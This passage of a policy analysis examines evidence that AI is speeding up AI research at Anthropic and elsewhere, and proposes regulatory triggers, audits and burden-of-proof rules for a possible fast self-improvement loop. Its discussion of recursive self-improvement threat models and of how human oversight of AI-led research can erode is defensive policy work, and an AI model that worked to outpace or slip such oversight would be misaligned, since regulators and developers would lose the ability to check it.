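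The value of β matters far more. Kwa uses one half because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but he is quite unsure of it. The formula gives 2.83 with that value, but it would give 1.9 if coding took up 30% of a researcher's time before AI and 4.3 if it took up 70%.

Some of the extra code adds little to research output. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, ten people who worked both with and without AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use it, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6. Adjusting for this reduces the eightfold increase in code to about 4.4. In a version of Kwa's model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the adjustment lowers the gain in research output to a factor of about 2. Some of the code is also barely useful, because Kwa's colleagues now build things they would never have written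 by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of which parts of a project depend on which others. With these adjustments, Kwa's central estimate is a factor of about 2.5.

Code per person rose to 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In the simplest version of Kwa's formula, those increases correspond to research output per person of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8 times the old level. Wordier code probably doesn't explain the trend, because AI was already writing most of the code when the trend began.

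None of this yet gives the speed of research as a whole, which also needs experiment compute. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A 2.83-fold increase in output per researcher then speeds up research only 1.77-fold, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold increase. This is probably why Anthropic could write in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's rate of progress, even though its engineers were producing several times as much code as before.

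### How much faster researchers would have to be working

Cotra makes the same calculation in the other direction, starting from METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, all the acceleration must come from software, so software progress must more than double. Researchers' labour is only one input to software progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up.

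The result depends on how much of the earlier progress came from software. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the recent gains in capability came from algorithmic progress, which favors the lower rows of this table. The last column applies the same reasoning to Kwa's estimate of 2.5.

| Share of earlier progress due to software | Speed-up in software needed to double overall progress | Increase in output per researcher this requires | Overall speed-up if output per researcher rises 2.5 times |
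|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times | 1.3 times |
| 67% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 2.3 times | 5.1 times | 1.5 times |

Cotra's own range is 4 to 9. She raises it to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and the remaining ones take more work. She thinks of a tenfold gain as every researcher having ten days for each calendar day, which she considers much more valuable than having ten times as many colleagues.

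Ten is four times Kwa's figure of 2.5. Some of the gap may be real, since Kwa's figure covers only help with coding and describes the second quarter, while Cotra's describes October. But for the whole gap to be real, output per researcher would need to have quadrupled in about five months. It seems at least as likely that METR's factor of 2 is somewhat too high or only partly due to AI. Kwa's figure implies that overall progress is 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as before, a range that includes the 1.4 METR found when it added other companies' models.

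Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their gain at about twelvefold. This agreement is weak support for her figure because the staff reports come from polls on the company's internal chat system. EconoTimes reports that METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

### What workers report and what trials find

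People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers completed some tasks with AI tools and some without. The tools slowed them down by about 20%, although the developers thought they had worked about 20% faster.

That result describes tools that are now long out of date, and a follow-up with newer ones had problems with recruitment and measurement. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so the trial would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it had no reliable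 way to time someone who supervises several agents at once.

Kwa cites a METR survey in which a wide range of engineers and researchers estimated that AI roughly doubled their own speed. In March 2026, the median Anthropic employee estimated a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says this is very unlikely to be literally true. If it were, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for staff who worked four times as fast, not only at coding but also in meetings and while thinking. Employees may have meant only that they finish four times as many tasks, including some they wouldn't have bothered with before.

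In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that a model automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

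Controlled trials are the best way to measure output per worker, but they have become nearly impossible to run. This is one reason to prefer measures of how fast the models themselves improve, which don't depend on people remembering how long tasks used to take.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic began to report who directs its research. An internal review found that Claude led 26% of research and development tasks, up from zero in February, while people supervised and gave only high-level direction (Waldvogel, 2026, *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work*, Washington Post). The company said that Claude never worked fully autonomously.

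This measures automation and doesn't convert directly into speed. By the formula for partial automation, research would be only 1.35 times as fast if Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. So if AI has doubled the pace, much of its effect must come from helping with work that people still lead. Counting tasks also gives a small bug fix the same weight as a decision about how to train the next model, unless the company weights the tasks.

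The trend may be more useful than the current level, because a closed loop would require the figure to approach 100%. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automating nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line from zero in February to 26% in September wouldn't reach 100% until spring 2028, so Todd has to assume that automation speeds up. It could instead slow down if the remaining tasks are the hardest.

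Anthropic's June report set out three futures that differ mainly in how far this trend goes. In the first, as 智东西 summarises the report, today's abilities spread through the economy but progress levels off, because more chips and data don't give AI a top researcher's judgment. In the second, productivity keeps compounding and a company of a hundred people does the work of a hundred thousand, but people still choose what to work on. The third is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors at a pace limited only by computing power. Unlike the other two, the third future requires that judgment can be automated.

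According to the June report, agents running on Claude proposed their own hypotheses for a problem in AI safety, designed and ran all the experiments, and closed 97% of a gap in performance. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. Anthropic also went back through records of real research and compared its model's choices of what to do next with the humans' choices. The model's choice was better 64% of the time. The company asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the code ran at about three times its original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026.

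These results are impressive, but in each case the model had a defined problem to work on, and two of the three problems had an automatic score. Making one training program 52 times as fast in a test doesn't do the same for Anthropic's actual training runs, because engineers have already optimised those. Picking the next step in an existing project is also easier than deciding whether the project is worth starting.

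### Why progress is getting harder to measure

METR's tests of publicly available models suggest that this last kind of judgment still lags. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, extends METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

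In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. Work that a program can check is also easier to measure, so AECI and similar indexes track the work that training improves most and may overstate how fast the rest of research is getting automated.

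METR rates each task by how long it takes people, but paying experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive, so the times for the longest tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's earlier analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. If those times were systematically off by as much as one person usually differs from another, every model's horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

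The doubling time of horizons is much more secure, and it changed by less than 10% in every version. That is mildly reassuring, because the doubling time matters more than the horizon itself for detecting acceleration. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

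### Is the pace still rising?

Faster growth in the time horizon gives some support to METR's finding at Anthropic. According to the June report, the horizon's doubling time had fallen from seven months to about four, a 1.75-fold increase in the rate of progress. But we can't tell from this what caused the increase. And a steady doubling every four months is a constant rate of exponential growth, like that of the laboratory in the opening example that speeds up once.

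The only published sign that Anthropic's pace has kept rising is weak. After trying various fits, dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. If so, the company would look more like the fast loop. But the two rates differ by only about 7.5 index points a year, or 1.9 points over three months. Two versions of the same model on METR's graph, which dprkay takes to be earlier and later stages of its training, differ by nearly as much. A change of that size could easily be noise, and being reasonably sure of it would take perhaps another six months of scores.

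Lorica reports that METR looked for obstacles that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. This is a serious loss, because whether the pace can keep rising depends on those bottlenecks. Many experts had expected less acceleration than METR found. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

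The cost of running AI could become a bottleneck. From a graph OpenAI published, dprkay finds that a researcher there at the 90th percentile of AI use was using $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. The real cost may be a tenth of that. Even then, five more doublings at the same pace would bring it to $24,000 a day within six months, more than any company would pay for most of its staff. Cheaper models would delay that point. These figures measure an input to OpenAI's research, so they don't show how much faster the research has become. The company's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times as fast in 2026 as in the previous few years, but larger training runs also reduce loss, so that ratio doesn't measure AI's contribution either.

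Growth in compute complicates all of these estimates. METR ruled out *faster growth* in training compute as the reason for the acceleration, but compute was still growing quickly throughout. Kwa estimates that it grew about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's rule makes research about 1.6 times as productive each year without help from AI. In a software-only loop, compute would stop growing. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore good evidence that AI now speeds up research, but much weaker evidence that the acceleration would continue on a fixed stock of chips.

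## What evidence should move a policymaker from one kind of limit to the other?

Evidence should change the choice of limit when it is much more likely under one view of takeoff speed than under the other. By that standard, the twofold speed-up at Anthropic is fairly weak evidence, because people on both sides could have predicted it. Other observations would be stronger evidence, but most take months to collect, and the companies hold most of the data.

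### How far one observation should move a belief

Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 20% chance of a fast loop, which is odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the loop is fast ÷ chance of it if progress is gradual)

An observation that is four times as likely under a fast loop as under a slow one raises the probability of a fast loop from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (even odds).

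Whether 50% is enough to justify a ban depends on the break-even probability. These are the four cases from earlier, in which an unchecked fast loop is nine times as bad as a needless ban:

| Chance that a ban holds | Chance of warning in time | Break-even probability | Better choice at 20% | Better choice at 50% | How many times likelier the evidence must be to move 20% to break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
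| 100% | 0% | 10% | Ban | Ban | None needed |
| 30% | 0% | 27% | Adjustable limit | Ban | 1.5 |
| 100% | 80% | 36% | Adjustable limit | Ban | 2.2 |
| 30% | 80% | 65% | Adjustable limit | Adjustable limit | 7.4 |

The observation changes the answer in the two middle rows. In the last row, the policymaker would need a second observation of the same strength, which would raise the probability to 80%.

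The second observation has to be independent of the first. A steeper trend in benchmark scores and a shorter gap between equal gains are two descriptions of the same graph. Someone who counted them separately would put the probability of a fast takeoff at 80% when the evidence supported only 50%.

### Why one doubling fits both views

A doubling in the pace of AI research is only weak evidence for the fast view, because it is likely on the gradual view too. On the gradual view, AI takes over coding and other well-specified work, and research speeds up until the remaining human work limits it. If AI did half the work almost instantly, the pace would double and stay there. On the fast view, the same doubling is the first of several. Suppose a policymaker thought a doubling was 90% likely on the fast view and 60% likely on the gradual view. A doubling would then be 1.5 times as likely on the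 fast view, so seeing one should raise a 20% belief in that view to only about 27%.

Even if the pace of software progress doubles and then holds steady, that implies growing help from AI in research, because, on Cotra's argument, the easy discoveries run out sooner. In the basic model with r at 1.2, research effort has to grow about threefold a year for software to double every six months, and tenfold a year for it to double every three months.

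Some forecasters moved a long way on METR's figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their group's scenario of a fast takeoff. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. But this is mainly a forecast of when AI could take over the research. An early first doubling is good evidence about the start date but much weaker evidence about the speed afterwards.

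### Five signals

| Signal | What a fast loop predicts | What gradual progress predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration over successive models | The acceleration factor keeps rising, for example from 2 to 4 | It rises once and levels off |
| Time between equal gains | Each gap is shorter than the last | Gaps shrink once, then hold steady or widen |
| Progress while experiment compute is flat | Software keeps doubling as fast as before, or faster | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
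| Choice of research directions | AI's proposals turn out as well as those of the best researchers | AI does more of the work, but people still choose better projects |
| Staff understanding of the work | It keeps falling across the whole laboratory | It falls in places and recovers when people take more time to review |

Evaluators can measure acceleration as METR did, from the slope of capability scores, though they need scores from several AI models to rule out a single jump. Even a lasting change of slope doesn't show whether AI progress has become self-amplifying, because in Burtsev's model fast progress and a self-amplifying loop can each occur without the other. If his reproduction number is 1.1 and six months pass between an improvement and the better system it helps produce, the effect of an advance takes at least three and a half years to double. If the number is 1.35 and the delay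 is six weeks, the effect could double in 14 weeks.

Burtsev would therefore estimate the strength of the feedback, and how fast research is getting harder, over several development cycles. He measures research ability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Existing tests don't show how much a better AI researcher speeds up the development of its successor. Chen and colleagues likewise found less work on measurement good enough for governance than on any other topic in their survey.

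The time between equal gains is easier to explain to a legislator. At Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 index points a year, a gain of five points took four months. At the recent pace of 29, it takes about two. If the next interval were really one month, that would be strong evidence of a fast self-improvement loop. But dprkay found a difference of about 1.6 points between apparent versions of one model, which equals about three weeks of progress at the current pace. A difference that size could make a two-month interval look close to one month. Evaluators should also date each model from when most staff could use it, as METR did, because a company can choose when to release a model publicly.

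### Holding the chips fixed

The most informative test would be to hold experiment compute flat and see whether software progress continues. This bears directly on the main dispute about a software-only loop, which is whether research labour can replace experiments. If AI did all the research, the fourth software doubling in the basic model would take 0.7 times as long as the first at r = 1.2 and 2.4 times as long at r = 0.7, a difference that is easy to detect. But if the model allows for duplicated work, the figures become 0.9 and 1.3, which might be too close to tell apart in noisy data.

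No leading laboratory has held its chips constant, so a regulator would have to ask a company to run the test with one team on a fixed allocation. If each doubling took three months, four would take about a year, which is a long time to wait if the self-improvement loop is fast. Early results could also mislead, because researchers would start with a backlog of ideas they had already tested on a growing supply of chips, so a regulator would want to see their records from before the allocation was fixed.

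Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides public data on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute data is essential here because a company could report no increase in "experiments" while running more of them under another heading.

### Who chooses the research

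Anthropic's 26% figure counts tasks that Claude leads after a person gives it a high-level request. Bodkin and colleagues add that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the company's research and development. Neither figure measures who decided what to ask for, so both could approach 100% while people still set every direction.

Chen and colleagues divide choosing a research direction into finding out whether an idea worked and deciding which ideas are worth testing. Better automatic checks would help with the first, but the survey's ranking of checking methods doesn't cover the second. An evaluator could have people and models each propose projects, fund some from both groups without revealing who proposed them, and compare the results. Research often takes months to produce results, so this evidence would arrive late.

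A laboratory could also record who proposed each major training decision and how often people overruled the AI. Approval rates are ambiguous, however, because people who accept 99% of the AI's proposals may be getting excellent proposals or may have stopped reading them.

### Whether staff still understand the work

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 test directly whether people understand the work they are responsible for. An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or an experiment and its conclusions. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, even if it consists of hundreds of agent runs, and must explain it without AI help in a meeting much like a thesis defence.

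As a group, the contributors must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process, and be familiar with the findings and their analysis. Only one of them needs to understand each important aspect, and they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. If nobody understands an important aspect, they stop developing the contribution and hold back any release that depends on it until they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release and has to roll back what it has already released.

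There are signs that researchers' understanding of their own work is slipping. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and thinks researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven work. The team also found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. Selsam is one person, and the drop in comments may partly reflect wordier code, but both findings are consistent with agents writing code faster than people can read it.

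A failed audit is weak evidence about takeoff speed by itself, because a slow laboratory with careless staff would fail and a fast one with excellent records might pass. It still matters to the choice of limit, because people who don't understand the work are less likely to notice trouble in time. That lowers the break-even probability, so a policymaker could reasonably support a ban without becoming more confident that a fast loop was coming.

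### Signals that would justify loosening

The clearest reason to loosen a limit would be evidence that the speed-up in AI progress levels off even as AI does much more research. Evaluators could measure this by estimating r, the returns to software research, from the company's records.

If cumulative effort grows tenfold while software improves 16-fold, r is 1.2, and a loop run entirely by AI would speed up. If software improves only fivefold, r is 0.7, and the loop would slow down. The estimate has to allow for any growth in chips, which would otherwise make r look too high.

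Other reassuring evidence would include longer gaps between equal gains, AI-chosen projects that keep doing worse than human-chosen ones, and audits that staff pass easily. A self-improvement loop can also fade after a real acceleration. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as a method approaches its limits. If the feedback starts at 1.5 times the strength needed for the loop to amplify itself, and its gain stays constant, the amplification stops a third of the way to those limits. A new method could restart the loop, so a regulator would want to keep measuring.

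A working limit can also mislead policymakers, because it makes progress level off, which can then seem to justify lifting the limit. A company that wanted a looser rule could add to the effect by delaying its next model. Estimating r helps because it compares progress with effort instead of time. Letting a small, closely watched part of the laboratory work without the limit would also help.

### Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold

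One company has already tested a trigger on itself. As of April 2026, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic's safety policy referred to dramatic acceleration in the pace of AI progress and gave a doubling as an example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is much more specific. The company treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also treats it as met if both of these hold:

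- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. If chips and algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, together they bring a ninefold gain, and doubling the rate makes it 81-fold.

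On 14 August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models up to 15 July. Its public position was that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. According to Brinsa, however, Anthropic put the central estimate at just under a factor of 2 in the private version and conceded that the true figure might be higher.

METR reviewed both versions and published its findings on 5 November. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. One of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

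While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors in its 26 October prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had happened before, and that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. These statements can both be true, because a trend can meet the threshold even if no single released model shows it.

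Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold 118 days after the date when METR thinks it had plausibly done so. Its recent internal models have come six weeks apart, and at that rate 118 days is enough time for nearly three. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by 19 November. Under the policy, the company responds to this threshold with comprehensive logs of AI development, ambitious security research, alignment assessments, better testing of safeguards and public reports, but it doesn't have to slow down. Anthropic also sets out stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

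### Lessons for wording, access and authority

A trigger should specify how certain evaluators must be that a threshold has been crossed. METR's main benchmark estimate was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. This result would not trigger a rule that required the whole range to be above 2, and it would fall 0.1 short under a rule that used the best estimate. It would clearly trigger a rule that applied whenever evaluators couldn't rule out 2. Anthropic's wording didn't specify the required certainty, which is a large part of why people with similar evidence could disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

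The phrase "observe or expect" is better drafted because it also covers forecasts. Benchmarks show acceleration only after the research that caused it, so a rule based only on observed scores will always take effect late. But forecasts are harder to check, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. A rule that allows forecasts needs to require companies to file them in advance, so that evaluators can compare them with what happens. The attribution test is also sensibly weak, because nobody could prove that automation caused the doubling. If the rule required proof, a company could spend years attributing the doubling to hiring.

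METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence. The company could decline individual requests and redact anything non-public, and METR never tried the unreleased models itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report under older, more restrictive terms. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but outsiders shouldn't have to rely on a company's goodwill.

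Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence recommends that the whole industry take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

Anthropic also decided for itself whether it had met its threshold. To its credit, it eventually said it had. Zinner found no announcement of this outside the prospectus, and investors can sue a company whose prospectus misleads them. One case can't show that legal liability prompted the disclosure, but it is a good argument for requiring companies to report acceleration, under penalty, and for having someone outside the company make the final decision.

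### Automatic triggers and the burden of proof

An automatic trigger changes the rule as soon as a measurement crosses a set threshold. It saves the weeks that officials would otherwise spend persuading one another, and companies can't lobby against it case by case. But a faulty measurement can set it off, and companies will learn to manipulate whatever it measures. An official with discretion can spot both problems, but can also be slow, timid or too close to the industry.

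A policymaker could make tightening automatic and require a decision to loosen. Tightening should also require less evidence than loosening, since the harm from acting too late can be irreversible. For example, a government could tighten the limit when its probability of a fast self-improvement loop rises above 35% and loosen it only when that probability falls below 15%. A government starting at 20% would tighten after seeing evidence 2.2 times as likely under a fast loop as under gradual progress, while one starting at 50% would need evidence 5.7 times as likely under gradual progress to loosen. The gap between the thresholds also prevents small changes in the estimate from repeatedly changing the limit.

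When nobody knows whether a model has crossed a threshold, the burden of proof determines whether the limit applies. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Anthropic's admission that it is increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models have crossed thresholds for automated research. If the regulator has to prove that a company crossed the line, the company can continue despite this uncertainty, whereas the limit takes effect if the company has to show that it hasn't. The company has the data and chooses how quickly to proceed, so it should carry the burden. Anthropic itself recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety and that third parties judge whether it is adequate.

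A rule that puts the burden of proof on companies could require them to prove something unprovable, such as that no future model will be dangerous. A narrower rule could instead require a company to show, with 90% confidence, that its rate of progress is below twice the baseline, which is the kind of claim that better data can settle.

### How early the trigger has to be

A trigger also needs a margin for the response lag. Suppose the government wants a limit to take hold before AI progress reaches F times its old rate. If the acceleration factor doubles every d months and the response lag is w months, the trigger has to be at

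F ÷ 2^(w/d)

With F at 4, that gives:

| Response lag | Factor doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 1.0 | Below 1 |

If the trigger is 1 or less, the limit has to be in force before any acceleration can be seen, so an adjustable rule becomes a bright line. The lag includes the time spent on measurement, and METR's work at Anthropic alone took eleven weeks.

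If the factor doubles every six months, it will rise from 2 to 4 during a six-month lag, so Anthropic's factor of 2 is about right if a fourfold pace is tolerable. Nobody knows how quickly the factor is growing, so a cautious regulator would assume a shorter doubling time than the one estimated from the data. Shortening the lag is more reliable because it helps however fast the factor grows.

### False alarms and limits that never end

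Sensitive triggers will sometimes go off by mistake. Suppose evaluators test a company every quarter, and each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72%. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut that to about 10% if the errors were independent, but it would delay the response by three months. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because if the baseline period was unusually slow, as METR suspects of Anthropic's, every later test will exaggerate the acceleration.

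The best protection against a false alarm is a mild first response. After one alarm, the regulator can lengthen the waiting period, which delays a company somewhat, and reserve a ban for stronger evidence. Anthropic's policy includes a similar idea, that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might trigger less demanding measures.

People may also stop taking an early-warning threshold seriously once a company crosses it and nothing bad happens, even though a well-placed threshold should be crossed before the danger arrives. A company may still have good reasons to revise the threshold, but it should do so before it knows which side of the new one it is on.

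The opposite worry is that restrictions outlive their purpose. An agency gets blamed for a disaster but little credit for a medicine that arrives sooner, so it has reason to keep every limit it imposes. Automatic expiry would solve that, but a limit could then lapse while AI is rapidly improving itself. A safer arrangement would keep the limit in place but require the agency to review it every six months, using tests for loosening it that were fixed in advance, and to publish its reasons for any refusal.

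### A specimen rule

Under an illustrative rule, which nobody has proposed, outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would estimate the acceleration factor every quarter against a baseline fixed in law.

| Step | What triggers it | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The law takes effect | A 30-day wait before a new frontier model may help to build its successors, and 20 comprehension audits a quarter |
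| 1 | The best estimate reaches 1.5, or the company can't show with 90% confidence that it is below 2 | The wait becomes 90 days |
| 2 | The best estimate reaches 2 and has risen by at least a quarter over the last three models | Training of agent-designed models may use at most 10% of the company's chips |
| 3 | The best estimate reaches 3, or software doublings get shorter three times in a row on flat experiment compute | No training of agent-designed models until the legislature votes to allow it |

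Steps 1 to 3 take effect automatically, and each keeps the limits of the steps before it. If a company withholds data, the regulator treats the test as failed. Three failed audits in a quarter move the company up one step. If its staff don't understand 5% of their contributions, 20 random audits have an 8% chance of producing at least three failures. If they don't understand 25%, the chance is 91%.

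Limits loosen one step at a time. Each loosening requires two consecutive quarters below the trigger, an estimated r below 1 and fewer than three failed audits in each quarter. The regulator decides, except at step 3, and publishes its reasons either way.

Under this rule, Anthropic's private estimate in August would have put the company on step 1 immediately, without any argument over whether 1.97 counts as 2. Moving to step 2 would have depended on whether the factor was still rising, which the public data are too noisy to show. The weakest part of the rule is step 3, which assumes a short response lag. If the factor were doubling every six months and the ban took hold four months after it reached 3, progress would already be almost five times as fast as the baseline.
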